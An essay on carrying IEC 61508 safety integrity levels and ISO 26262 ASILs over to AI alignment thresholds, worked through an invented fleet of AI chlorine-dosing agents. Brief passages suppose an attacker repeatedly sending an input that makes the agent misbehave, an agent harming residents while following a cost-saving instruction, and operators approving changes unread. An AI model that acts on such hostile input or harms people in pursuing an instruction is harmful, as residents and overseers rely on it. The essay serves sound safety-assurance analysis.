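# Safety integrity levels and tolerable failure rates as templates for AI alignment thresholds

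## The idea of an alignment threshold stated as a failure rate

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with automatic protection, such as the switch that shuts down a boiler when its pressure climbs too high. Engineers in this field accept that equipment sometimes fails. They decide how often society can tolerate an accident of a given severity, calculate how rarely the protection must fail to keep accidents below that frequency, and then build and check the protection to meet that target. Protection against worse accidents must meet a stricter grade. IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines the best-known grades, four safety integrity levels (SILs) of which SIL 4 is the strictest.

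AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. Researchers have many tests for bad behaviour, but they have not agreed on how good the results must be before an AI system may, for example, control the chemicals in a town's water. One natural proposal is to set a maximum failure rate, as safety engineers do, and lower it as the possible harm grows.

### How the two fields met

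Safety engineering emerged in the 1970s and 1980s after a run of serious accidents at nuclear power stations and chemical works, on railways and in the air (EE Journal, 2017). Equipment was then mostly mechanical, with relays opening valves and running pumps. During the 1980s, plants began using computers for safety functions, often badly. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011), a text older than its online date, describes inadequate safety requirements, poor software checks, and documentation that did not match what was in the plant. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), issued a booklet on microprocessors in 1981 and full guidelines in 1987. Demand for more general guidance led to IEC 61508, first published in parts between 1998 and 2000. The second edition, from 2010, is still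 in force, and a third should follow in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*.

These documents were slow to address AI. As *AI at work* (2021) points out, the 2010 edition mentions AI as a technique for predicting and controlling faults but does not cover the peculiarities of AI systems themselves. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (January 2024) filled part of the gap. AI researchers had already started borrowing from safety engineering, but Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, complained that they were borrowing the wrong methods, ones meant for hardware that wears out. Since 2024, AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute have taken up the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. Feakins, Habli and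 Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think this work has strayed far from what safety engineers mean by the term. They also suggest that an equivalent of SILs for the most capable AI models could be a useful research direction, though they admit that safety engineers have long had reservations about SILs.

### The engineers' vocabulary

ISO/IEC reprints the IEC's definitions of harm, hazard and risk. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as an excessive chemical dose reaching drinking water, which could make residents ill. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so an engineer can compare a one-in-ten chance of a few upset stomachs with a one-in-a-million chance of a mass poisoning.

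How to combine the two is less settled than it sounds. *Definitions and Terminology* goes back to a 1711 paper by the mathematician Abraham de Moivre, in which risk is the expected value of the harm, roughly probability times severity. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, apply the same idea to AI agents, systems that take actions with software tools as well as producing text. Their safety score is

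safety = 1 − P(violation) × E(severity | violation)

where a violation is a task in which the agent breaks a preset constraint, and severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits a grave violation in 1 task out of 100 scores 0.99. So does an agent that commits a minor one in 4 tasks out of 100. Rabanser and colleagues keep this score out of their overall reliability average, because averaging would bury rare catastrophes. The multiplication already buries some of them.

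A safety function is an action that keeps equipment safe or returns it to safety. The ILO Encyclopaedia gives the example of a valve that opens to let water into a vessel once the temperature reaches a set value. Engineers measure the failure of such functions in two ways, depending on how often the function is needed. A relief valve may sit idle for years, so engineers measure its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when needed. A valve that sticks shut 1 time in 100 when it should open has a PFD of 0.01. Power steering works for the whole journey, so engineers measure its dangerous failures per hour. IEC 61508 defines safety integrity levels on both scales.

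The remaining distinction, between random and systematic failures, causes most of the trouble for AI. A random failure comes from wear or chance in hardware, such as a corroded spring or a burnt-out relay contact. An engineer can estimate its rate from the records of thousands of similar parts. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or training, and it recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur. Software that reads milligrams as grams will get the dose wrong every time that input arrives, in every plant that runs it. Systematic failures matter a great deal even without AI. The ILO Encyclopaedia reports that when HSE analysed 34 incidents involving control systems, 60% of the failures had existed before the system went into use.

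Misbehaviour by an AI model is a systematic failure, since trained weights do not wear out as hardware does. It can still look random because many models choose their outputs partly by chance, so the same input might produce a bad action once in a thousand runs. A tester can estimate that probability, but it applies only to that input. The failure rate in service also depends on how often such inputs occur.

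### An invented fleet of water plants

Suppose a company runs one AI agent at 1,000 water-treatment plants, where it adjusts the dosing of chemicals such as chlorine. The agent makes 100 changes a day at each plant, or 36,500 a year, and 100,000 a day across all the plants. Most mistakes would waste a little chemical, but a dangerous change could poison a town.

All the plants use the same AI model, here meaning the trained network and its numerical weights, and each plant runs its own copy, called an instance. An alignment threshold is the standard of behaviour an AI system must meet before a given use is acceptable. Stated as a failure rate, it might be "no more than one dangerous change in a million". That rate allows a dangerous change about once every 27 years at a single plant, but one every ten days across the fleet.

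*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) quotes ISO/PAS 8800, a document on AI safety in road vehicles, which defines alignment in terms of human values and what people expect the system to do. Khlaaf objects to treating anything of that kind as safety, because a system can do exactly what its owners wanted and still hurt people. For example, an agent told to save on chemicals might do so by leaving bacteria in the water. She regards the owners' wishes as an ordinary system requirement and argues that safety needs its own analysis of what could go wrong, however good the intentions. She seems right, and a threshold can accommodate her point, but it has to count dangerous changes whatever their cause, including those that follow from instructions.

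### The argument for carrying failure rates over to AI

Proposals to borrow from safety engineering rarely spell out everything they rely on. Written out in full, the argument for failure-rate thresholds looks like this:

1. People can agree on a tolerable frequency of harm.
2. They can define what counts as a failure.
3. Developers can demonstrate the failure rate a system achieves.
4. Failures of different copies and safeguards are independent enough for engineers to combine their rates.
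5. Nobody is searching for the inputs that cause failure.

Therefore, regulators and developers can state alignment thresholds as graded failure rates.

There is plenty of precedent for agreeing on a tolerable figure. In US aviation, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A former ExxonMobil reliability engineer gives a much rougher figure for oil and gas in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI. The engineer puts the highest risk that companies routinely accept from a single source at about a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death.

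Applying that second number to each water plant gives a limit of one dangerous change in 365 million. If every dangerous change poisoned a town, the fleet would still poison one about once in ten years. The engineer adds that accepting a 1 in 10,000 risk for one worker is quite different from accepting it for a nearby city. So people have to decide whether the number applies to a plant or to the whole fleet before they argue about its size. AI companies have mostly avoided numbers of this kind. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards, and the engineer knows of no major lab that has published a concrete estimate of the risk that remains after those safeguards.

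Defining a failure is harder than it looks. The engineers' definition can cover misbehaviour. A presenter on Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* reads out a note under which a function may consist of behaviour to avoid, and any occurrence of that behaviour is a failure. The rule "never push chlorine above a set concentration" fits this definition exactly, but "never mislead the operator about why the dose changed" fits it much less well, and ISO/IEC lists the lack of a specification written in advance among the basic problems of checking AI systems.

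The third premise already had problems before AI. The ILO Encyclopaedia says that quantifying the failure probability of complex safety systems that contain software is difficult and often impossible, and that testing is necessary but not sufficient. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) nevertheless proposes measuring how often an agent takes unsafe actions and using the rate as quantitative evidence for functional-safety analysis. That evidence could be useful, but a test run of ordinary size is far too small to establish a rate as low as one failure in 365 million.

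*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses numbers to show how much the risk from combined safety techniques depends on whether they fail independently. A single technique that fails 1 time in 100 is far less safe than ten techniques that each fail 1 time in 10, if the ten fail independently and disaster requires all of them to fail at once. The probability of disaster is then one in ten billion. If the ten always fail together from one shared cause, the probability is 1 in 10, ten times worse than with the single technique. Copies of a model raise the same worry, because 1,000 instances with identical weights share any mistakes those weights contain.

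Safety engineers have usually been able to take the last premise for granted or leave it to colleagues. A draft of the third edition of IEC 61508 from BSI, the British standards body, states that the standard does not cover precautions against unauthorised people who damage or interfere with a safety system. A spring corrodes the same way whether or not anyone is watching. But an attacker who finds one message that makes the dosing agent misbehave can send it repeatedly, and a failure rate measured on ordinary inputs does not account for that.

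### Three things that might carry over

"SILs for AI" could mean a numerical target for the model itself, a grade for how rigorously developers build and check it, or a numerical target for a safeguard around it. People switch between these meanings, which depend on the five premises to different degrees.

On the most literal reading, the threshold is a target for the model, so the dosing agent may make at most one dangerous change in so many million. This reading needs all five premises, and safety engineers would find it an odd place to start. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because test planes don't crash. On this view, a good measured failure rate is one piece of evidence among several.

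A grade of rigour is closer to how IEC 61508 treats software. Khlaaf explains that because software failures are systematic, developers apply stricter design and checking techniques for higher SILs instead of measuring failures as they do for parts that wear out. The water company would then have to show how its supplier trained, reviewed and tested the agent, with more demanding methods than a supplier of hotel-booking software would need. The argument would depend much less on the third premise, but suitable methods may not exist. Khlaaf argued in 2023 that many of the standard ones, including formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification), do not transfer to machine-learning models, whose design determines how they learn but not what they learn. She allowed that equivalents were under development. Even so, a careful process gives less assurance about a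 trained model than about a program written line by line.

The remaining option is to set the failure-rate threshold for a simpler system instead of the agent. ISO/IEC explicitly includes the use of a safety function without AI to protect equipment under AI control. At each water plant, this might be a hard-wired limiter that shuts the dosing valve when the chlorine concentration passes a fixed limit. If one in a million of the agent's changes is dangerous, or about 36 a year across the fleet, and the limiter has a PFD of 1 in 1,000, a dangerous dose gets through somewhere in the fleet about once in 27 years, instead of every ten days without limiters. The second and third premises are far less troublesome here because engineers know how to define a valve's failure and estimate its rate.

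But the limiter only covers the hazard its designers had in mind, so it does nothing if the agent adds too little chlorine. The multiplication is also valid only if the agent and limiter fail independently. If both rely on the same chlorine sensor and it sticks at a low reading, the agent keeps raising the dose and the limiter never trips.

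## Safety integrity levels in IEC 61508

The limiter in the water-plant example has a PFD of 1 in 1,000, which puts it in SIL 2, at the boundary with SIL 3. The table below gives all four levels on both scales, with the risk reduction that the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) lists for each PFD band.

| Level | Occasional use: average PFD | Risk reduction | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
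|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Each level allows a tenth of the failures of the level below it. A function in continuous use may fail dangerously about once in 11 years at the loose end of SIL 1, and about once in 114,000 years at the strict end of SIL 4. There is no SIL 5, and *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) explains that engineers who need a PFD below 10⁻⁵ assume that nobody can build such a function and redesign the plant. Some industries also rule out SIL 4, although railway signalling relies on it.

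### Which scale applies

Engineers use the PFD for a function that has to act less than once a year, and the hourly failure rate for one that acts more often or all the time.

There are two scales because of maintenance. A shutdown valve can stick without anyone noticing, so staff exercise it at intervals, which is called a proof test. The PFD is lower because of these tests, on the assumption that a test will usually reveal a stuck valve before an emergency occurs. If emergencies come more often than tests, the valve's failure is likely to be discovered in an emergency, and the tests do little to reduce the risk. According to a document from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, the 1998 edition therefore also counted a function as high-demand if demands came more than twice as often as proof tests.

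The two scales agree at the dividing line of one demand a year. Redmill (2000) points out in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* that a year is roughly 10,000 hours. A function with one demand a year and a PFD of 10⁻³ therefore fails about 10⁻⁷ times an hour, and both figures mark the strict end of SIL 2.

The dosing agent makes about four changes an hour, so the hourly scale would apply to it. A rate of one dangerous change in a million is about 4 × 10⁻⁶ an hour for each plant, in the SIL 1 band. The limit derived from the oil and gas figure, one in 365 million, is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, in the SIL 3 band and just short of SIL 4. It is a separate question whether such a number is enough to assign the agent a SIL.

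The right scale for the limiter depends on how often the agent makes a dangerous change. If one change in a million is dangerous, each limiter has to act about once in 27 years. If more than one change in 36,500 were dangerous, the limiter would have to act more than once a year, and its PFD would no longer be the right measure.

### Deriving a level

Suppose that the pressure in a chemical vessel would rise high enough to burst it 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years, if the plant had no protection beyond its ordinary controls. Engineers estimate such figures from failure records and their own experience. Suppose also that the company tolerates 5 × 10⁻⁵ bursts a year, or one in 20,000 years, a figure that in practice comes from law and company policy as much as from engineering. Dividing the tolerable frequency by the unprotected one gives the PFD:

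PFD = (5 × 10⁻⁵) ÷ 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁴

The protective function may fail 1 time in 2,000, and the table puts that in SIL 3.

A SIL is less precise than a PFD. A SIL 3 function with a PFD of 9 × 10⁻⁴ would allow 9 × 10⁻⁵ bursts a year, nearly twice what the company tolerates. A careful specification therefore states both the level and a number. In an example from an IEC (2022) overview of the standard, valve Y must open within 2 seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar, at SIL 2 and with a risk reduction of 150. The required SIL also depends on the estimate of how often the pressure in the vessel gets too high. If this happens once a year rather than once in ten years, the same target requires a PFD of 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is SIL 4.

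Often nobody has a good figure to start from, so Part 5 of the standard describes several other methods, as illustrations rather than a definitive account (IEC, 2010). Teaching slides from the University of Edinburgh list the risk graph among them, which is a decision tree that uses verbal categories instead of frequencies. The team first judges how bad the accident would be, from a minor injury to many deaths. It then judges whether people are in the danger zone rarely or often, whether they would have any chance of escaping, and finally how likely the event would be without the safety function. In the usual layout, each step down in likelihood lowers the required level by one.

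For the vessel, a team might rate the consequence as several deaths, exposure as frequent, escape as almost impossible and likelihood as low. Whether these choices lead to SIL 3 depends on the frequencies the company assumed when it drew the graph. A company that calibrated its graph to the same target of one burst in 20,000 years should get the same answer as the division. The method is quick, but the tolerable frequency is only implicit in the graph, so people are less likely to argue about it.

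Layers of protection analysis uses the same arithmetic but also counts the safeguards a plant already has. The team fills in a table with one row for each event that could start the accident. In each row, they multiply the event's yearly frequency by the failure probability of every safeguard that might prevent the accident. They then add up the rows and compare the total with the tolerable frequency. In Lundteigen's example, the existing safeguards limit tank explosions to one in 833 years, against a target of one in 10,000 years. Adding a function with a PFD of 0.05, which is only SIL 1, reduces the frequency to one in 16,667 years.

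The vessel could benefit in the same way from a spring-loaded relief valve. If the valve fails to open 1 time in 20, it alone would cut bursts from 0.1 to 0.005 a year. The electronic function would then need a PFD of only 0.01, which is the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, where Lundteigen picks the stricter level. The valve would therefore lower the requirement on the electronic function from SIL 3 to SIL 2, although it gets no SIL of its own because it is mechanical and the standard covers only electrical and electronic equipment.

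As with the agent and the limiter, multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, counts a safeguard as an independent layer only if engineers can demonstrate that no shared cause could disable both it and another safeguard.

A plant's ordinary control system may count as a layer, but Lundteigen allows it a failure probability no lower than 0.1, the minimum performance expected of a SIL 1 function. It gets no credit when its own malfunction starts the accident. An AI agent that adjusts chemical doses is part of the control system. Under these rules, its ability to notice and correct a problem elsewhere in the plant could lower the estimated risk by a factor of ten at most, and it would get no credit for protecting against its own dangerous changes.

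### Random failures get a calculation

A PFD target applies to the whole function, from the sensor through the controller to the valve. Engineers check a design against it by calculating how often random hardware failures would leave the function out of action. For a single component that staff test regularly, the calculation is roughly

PFD ≈ λT ÷ 2

where λ is the hourly rate of dangerous failures that nobody notices and T is the number of hours between proof tests. The division by two is there because a fault has, on average, been present for half the interval when the test finds it. A valve with one such failure in a million hours and a yearly test has a PFD of about 0.0044, which is SIL 2. To bring the valve alone down to 5 × 10⁻⁴, staff would have to test it about every six weeks, or engineers would have to add a second valve. Lundteigen remarks that extra testing does not make the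 equipment any more reliable. It only compensates for unreliability.

Even for hardware, IEC 61508 requires more than a calculated failure probability. Optimistic failure rates make the probability of failure on demand look lower than it is, so the standard also sets a minimum amount of redundancy. This rule is stricter for complex devices. A plain switch counts as simple because engineers know all the ways it can fail. A controller with a processor and software usually counts as complex because nobody can list every way it might fail, so it needs more redundancy to reach the same safety integrity level.

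### Systematic failures get prescribed methods

Adding a second valve does not protect against a mistake in the shutdown program. IEC 61508 addresses systematic failures, which include every software fault, by prescribing methods of specifying, writing and checking that become stricter as the SIL rises. A component's systematic capability, rated from SC 1 to SC 4, expresses how much confidence its development gives that no built-in mistake will defeat the safety function. A component rated SC 2 cannot be used on its own for a SIL 3 function.

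The IEC's draft of the software part (2025) lists the methods in long tables, with separate ones for requirements, architecture, programming language, testing, later modifications and several other stages. Each method has a grade for each SIL. Developers must use mandatory methods and explain why if they skip a highly recommended one. Automatically analysing code for error-prone constructs has no recommendation at SIL 1 or SIL 2 but is highly recommended at SIL 3 and SIL 4. Project management is mandatory at every level, but what is acceptable at SIL 1 is too weak for SIL 3.

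These rules affect even routine programming. ABB, a maker of industrial controllers, lets customers program its safety controller in a flow-chart language only up to SIL 2. Customers may write programs as text up to SIL 3, but without loops. If they break certain rules, the engineering tool won't load the program.

According to the IEC, designers in the 1970s concentrated on random hardware failures, and SILs were developed because systematic failures were also important. In HSE's study of 34 control-system incidents, the primary cause lay in the specification in 44% of cases and in changes made after the plant had started up in another 20%, so more reliable hardware would not have prevented most of them.

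Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, recounts that HSE introduced a level of safety integrity as a substitute for a failure rate, because people thought that systematic failures could not be treated probabilistically. IEC 61508 later defined a set of levels and attached failure rates to them, so each level now stands for both a failure rate that engineers calculate and a set of methods that programmers follow.

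In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) find it odd that the safety function has a failure-rate target, yet IEC 61508 does not require anyone to demonstrate the reliability of the software inside it. They argue that the software has a target too, since the function cannot meet its own if the software fails too often. They think reliability demonstrations should be routine, but know of very few that anyone has carried out and adequately shown to assessors.

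Some developers try to show that software is reliable enough by counting hours of trouble-free operation. Ladkin and Littlewood say this generally fails, even with enough hours, because the statistics hold only if future inputs have exactly the same distribution as past ones. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches the software into maintenance mode. The old records don't contain this combination because nobody thought of maintenance as normal operation. Inputs at a new plant differ only in that they occasionally include it, and each time the software stops doing its job.

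### Do stricter methods produce lower failure rates?

Johnson, in *Safety Integrity Levels*, calls the reasoning circular. Developers follow a recommended process because nobody can measure the software's failure rate, but then somebody has to measure whether the process worked. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, wrote that nobody had ever demonstrated a reliable correlation between following a development process and product quality. Bishop (2005) found "no technical basis" for linking the recommended techniques to the failure rates in the table, and thought a link might hold on average at best.

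Bishop also had data. He took a safety-related program of 200,000 lines whose developers had followed a process that complied with SIL 1, and which he considered fairly typical. They had found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous. From the trend he estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained when the program went into operational testing. To turn faults into a failure rate, he used a worst-case formula:

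λ ≤ N ÷ (eT)

Here λ is the failure rate, N is the number of faults that remain, T is the hours of testing and e is about 2.718. The formula assumes that the inputs keep the same pattern and that developers fix each fault the first time it causes a failure. With one or two faults and 1,060 hours of testing, it predicts a dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours at worst, while SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures.

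This is one project, and the prediction was a pessimistic bound. The equipment later ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure. But even on an assumption that makes the software look more reliable, and that Bishop himself calls quite unjustified, the estimate is still only 14,000 hours, about a seventh of what SIL 1 requires. Nobody was in danger, because other safeguards at the site dealt with most of the consequences. The case shows that a team can follow the methods for the lowest level and still miss the failure rate that level requires by a wide margin.

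The problem is worse for larger programs, because the tables prescribe the same methods regardless of program length, while the number of faults tends to grow with the number of lines. Bishop estimated that the same process would have met the SIL 1 target for a program of 10,000 lines.

His remedy was to define the software half of a SIL by the number of dangerous faults that remain. With 10,000 hours of testing, his formula allows an average of 0.27 dangerous faults at SIL 1 and 0.0003 at SIL 4. A fractional average translates into a probability, so the developer of a SIL 4 program would need to be about 99.97% sure that it contained no dangerous faults.

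Defenders of SILs mostly defend them on more modest grounds than the failure rates. Lundteigen argues that engineers need a SIL as well as a PFD because the PFD gives them little guidance. A programmer cannot work out from a PFD of 5 × 10⁻⁴ which language to use, nor can a manager work out who should review the code, but the tables of methods give guidance on both. Redmill accepts that following the process cannot prove that a system has met its SIL, but thinks it increases confidence. He also regards the numbers as useful reference points between industries, and as targets in case measurement improves. Bishop concedes that the steep rise in rigour makes some sense, since each level demands ten times fewer dangerous faults than the one below. Even Ladkin makes an exception for rigorous mathematical methods, which he says demonstrably eliminate whole classes of error, though they cannot support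 claims of extremely low failure rates either.

These are fair replies, and they justify using SILs to decide how much effort to put into a piece of software. None of them supports the stronger claim that software developed using SIL 3 methods will fail less than once in 1,000 demands.

### Misuse of the label

Redmill also objects to how people use SILs. Suppliers advertise a "SIL 3 pump", although a SIL belongs to a safety function in a particular plant, and a pump that is safe enough in one place may not be in another. Somebody once told him that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3". A British defence standard allowed such combinations under strict conditions of independence, but IEC 61508 did not. He also objects to people who estimate a failure rate, look it up in the table and announce the level without following the methods.

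He adds that a safety function can create hazards of its own. A fire system that releases a smothering agent when there is no fire could hurt a room full of people, and a high SIL for putting out fires does not cover that hazard. Similarly, if the limiter at the water plants shuts off the chlorine because of a false reading, bacteria may reach the town, so the company would need to analyse that hazard separately.

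The IEC has slowly acted on some of this. Voting on the first part of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026. According to the IEC (2026), the new text clarifies the difference between the SIL that a function requires and the systematic capability that a component has achieved, which people blur when they speak of a "SIL 3 pump". The new edition also revises the annex on operating history that Ladkin and Littlewood criticised, and the IEC promises new explanations and examples. The committee has kept the basic division between calculations for hardware and prescribed methods.

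### Where an AI model would fall

The computer that runs the dosing agent has memory chips and power supplies that wear out, and engineers can calculate their failure rate as they would for any other controller. The model's failures are all systematic, and IEC 61508 addresses systematic failures by prescribing development methods. The developer would therefore have to show that it made the model by methods rigorous enough for the required safety integrity level.

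A test result could not replace those methods. If the agent made one dangerous change in a million during testing, its rate would fall in the SIL 1 band, but calling it a SIL 1 agent on that basis would be the shortcut Redmill objected to in 2000.

As Khlaaf warned, the difficulty is with the methods themselves. They are meant to ensure that software has certain properties. Lundteigen, who reads the 2010 edition as not permitting AI, discusses several that are hard to achieve with a trained model. The specification should be correct, but much of a model's specification is implicit in its training data. The design should be free of faults, but reviewers cannot read through a model as they would a program. The software should also be predictable and simple enough to understand.

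Bishop's remedy, which depends on counting faults and fixing them one at a time, is also hard to apply to a neural network, which has no faulty line that a developer could find and correct. An AI model would thus fall under the part of the standard where the link between methods and failure rates was already weakest for ordinary software, and most of those methods would be unavailable for it.

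## Severity, exposure and controllability in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first released it in 2011. *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), which ISO has since listed for revision, contains the rules for rating risks. The grades are automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), which run from A to D, the strictest.

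An automotive team combines a malfunction with a driving situation and rates the resulting event on three scales. Unlike the pressure vessel engineers, it does not start from a tolerable accident frequency. ISO (2018) defines the classes roughly as follows.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure to the situation (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | More than 99% of average drivers would avoid harm |
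| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% of driving time, or a few times a year | 90% to 99% would avoid harm |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or death | 1% to 10% of driving time, or at least monthly | Fewer than 90% would avoid harm |
| 4 | (no such class) | Over 10% of driving time, or almost every drive | (no such class) |

An event counts as S3 if the chance of a critical or fatal injury exceeds 10%. For exposure, snow and ice are E2, a wet road is E3 and motorway driving is E4. Each scale also has a class 0, for events such as an aeroplane landing on the motorway, and events in this class need no ASIL. A team in reasonable doubt about which class applies has to choose the higher one.

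ISO prints the resulting levels as a table of 36 cells, but a simple sum reproduces every one of them:

S + E + C = 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A.

Anything lower is labeled QM, for quality management, which means a company's ordinary quality processes are enough. Half the cells are QM and only one is D.

The sum works because ISO spaces both the exposure and the controllability classes a factor of ten apart, so adding class numbers amounts to multiplying probabilities. The severity classes have no such spacing, but in the table each step of severity counts as much as a tenfold change in probability.

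ISO 26262 does not require anyone to rate how often the malfunction itself occurs. The risk graph in IEC 61508 has a parameter for how likely the event would be without the safety function, but ISO deliberately left out an equivalent. The ASIL determines how hard the team must work to make faults rare, so the fault rate is a result of the process, not an input.

### A drifting car and a surging bus

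*Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (2018), published by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, applies the scheme. In one case, the system is steering a car at over 100 km/h on a divided highway, and the driver isn't watching the road as they should be. The system steers too little, and the car leaves the road and hits something solid. NHTSA rated this S3 because someone could die, E4 because people spend more than a tenth of their driving time in such conditions, and C3 because the driver is unlikely to react in time. The three ratings add up to 10, so the system needs ASIL D.

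The level here depends almost entirely on how quickly an inattentive driver responds. If 95% of drivers would steer in time, controllability would be C2 and the level would drop to ASIL C. NHTSA cites one study in which distracted drivers took about 0.7 seconds to steer after a warning, and others in which drivers needed about 10 seconds to turn their attention back to the road. At 110 km/h, the car travels 21 metres in 0.7 seconds and 306 metres in 10 seconds.

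The same malfunction can also get different ASILs in different systems. In a study of buses, the US Federal Transit Administration rated excessive acceleration ASIL C in adaptive cruise control, because the bus could hit a pedestrian at over 30 miles an hour. In automated parking it was rated ASIL A, because at low speed the injuries are milder and the driver has more time to react. No bus system in the study reached ASIL D. The analysts gave bus drivers a better controllability rating than ordinary motorists because of their training.

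A team could cheat by defining driving situations too narrowly. Motorway driving is E4, but motorway driving in fog at dusk with a trailer might be E1, so splitting every hazard this way could produce a long list of low integrity levels. ISO warns against this and tells teams to group similar situations. Each hazard then takes the highest level assigned to any of its situations.

### What a level requires

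Each ASIL has a set of recommended methods, much as a SIL does, and the higher levels also have a target rate for random hardware failures. The hardware part of the standard suggests a target below 10⁻⁸ an hour for ASIL D and below 10⁻⁷ for both B and C (ISO, 2018). The target is mandatory for C and D but only recommended for B, and A has none (*Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics According to ISO*, 2016). In IEC 61508's table, 10⁻⁸ is the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4.

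ISO notes that these numbers have no absolute significance and are mainly useful for comparing a new design with existing ones. A company may instead derive its target from a similar design that it already trusts. If up to ten systems could each cause the same dangerous event, each may have its own allowance of 10⁻⁸, so the total can be ten times higher. As in IEC 61508, these targets do not cover software.

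Decomposition lets a team avoid building everything to the strictest level by dividing one requirement between two independent elements, each of which then needs a lower ASIL. Two elements at ASIL B can together carry an ASIL D requirement, and so can one at ASIL C with one at ASIL A. This is close to the "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3" that Redmill objected to, except that the team must analyse whether one cause could defeat both elements. If it cannot show that the elements are free from interference, it must build both to the highest level.

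Splitting a safety requirement between two AI models that check each other is hard to justify at present. Two models trained on the same data could easily make the same mistake, and *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) lists the safety effect of redundant AI models among the questions that researchers have not yet answered.

### Rating the dosing agent

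The ISO 26262 scales for severity, exposure and controllability are general enough to try on the invented fleet, although the standard does not apply to waterworks. One example of a hazard is an excessive chlorine dose reaching drinking water.

Severity is S3, since a dangerous change could kill people. Exposure is E4 because the plant supplies water all day and the agent adjusts the dose about every 14 minutes, so a bad change could do harm at almost any time. Counting only the periods when the storage tank is too low to dilute an overdose, perhaps 5% of the time, would reduce exposure to E3, but ISO warns against dividing up operating time in this way, and the higher class is safer.

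Controllability is the most debatable of the three ratings. An operator might notice a rising chlorine reading, but the water may already be flowing to homes by then, and residents usually don't know it is bad until they drink it. C3 therefore seems right, which brings the total to 10 and means the agent needs ASIL D.

The company could try to improve the rating by having an operator approve every change. If operators caught 95% of the dangerous ones, controllability would be C2 and the level would drop to C. But if an operator approved 100 changes a day and one in a million was dangerous, they would see a dangerous one about once in 27 years, and they would probably not keep reading carefully for that long. ISO 26262 lets teams assume that a driver is rested, licensed and law-abiding, but teams must also consider foreseeable misuse, which would clearly include clicking "approve" without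 reading.

ASIL D would set a target of 10⁻⁸ dangerous hardware failures an hour for the computer that runs the agent, but again no target for the model itself. That rate is one failure in about 11,400 years at a single plant, or one in about 11 years across the fleet.

### Where severity and controllability run out

A crash that kills one driver is rated S3, the highest severity class, and the poisoning of a town would get the same rating. ISO tells teams to focus on the harm to each person at risk, which is sensible for cars because an accident rarely kills more than a few people. But the scale can't distinguish such an accident from one that could kill thousands. If severity kept rising above S3 by one class for every tenfold increase in deaths, an accident that killed 1,000 people would be S6. The agent's total would then be 13, three steps beyond the strictest existing level.

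Controllability assumes that somebody is there to notice and act. NHTSA found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on how to rate it for highly automated vehicles, some of which have no steering wheel or pedals, and settled on C3 for all of them. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception*, faced the same problem when they rated weaknesses of the neural networks that self-driving cars use to see. They chose C3 for hidden failures, because the driver would not know anything was wrong, and for deliberately misleading images, because a fully automated car has no driver to fall back on. Only implausible outputs, such as detecting an obstacle that isn't there, got C2.

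C3 is the correct rating in such cases, but if nearly every system is rated C3, controllability no longer distinguishes between them. Any AI system that acts alone and could kill someone is rated S3 and C3, so its level depends only on exposure: E4 gives ASIL D, E3 gives C, E2 gives B and E1 gives A.

### Exposure and the size of the fleet

That puts a lot of weight on exposure. ISO 26262 requires teams to estimate exposure without considering how many vehicles carry the system, a rule that suits cars much better than copies of an AI model.

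ISO gives a good reason for having teams rate exposure as if every vehicle had the system. Each driver then gets the same protection, however many cars the company sells. Without this rule, the maker of a rare sports car could argue that hardly anyone is exposed to its faulty brakes because hardly anyone owns the car, and those few owners would get worse protection than everyone else.

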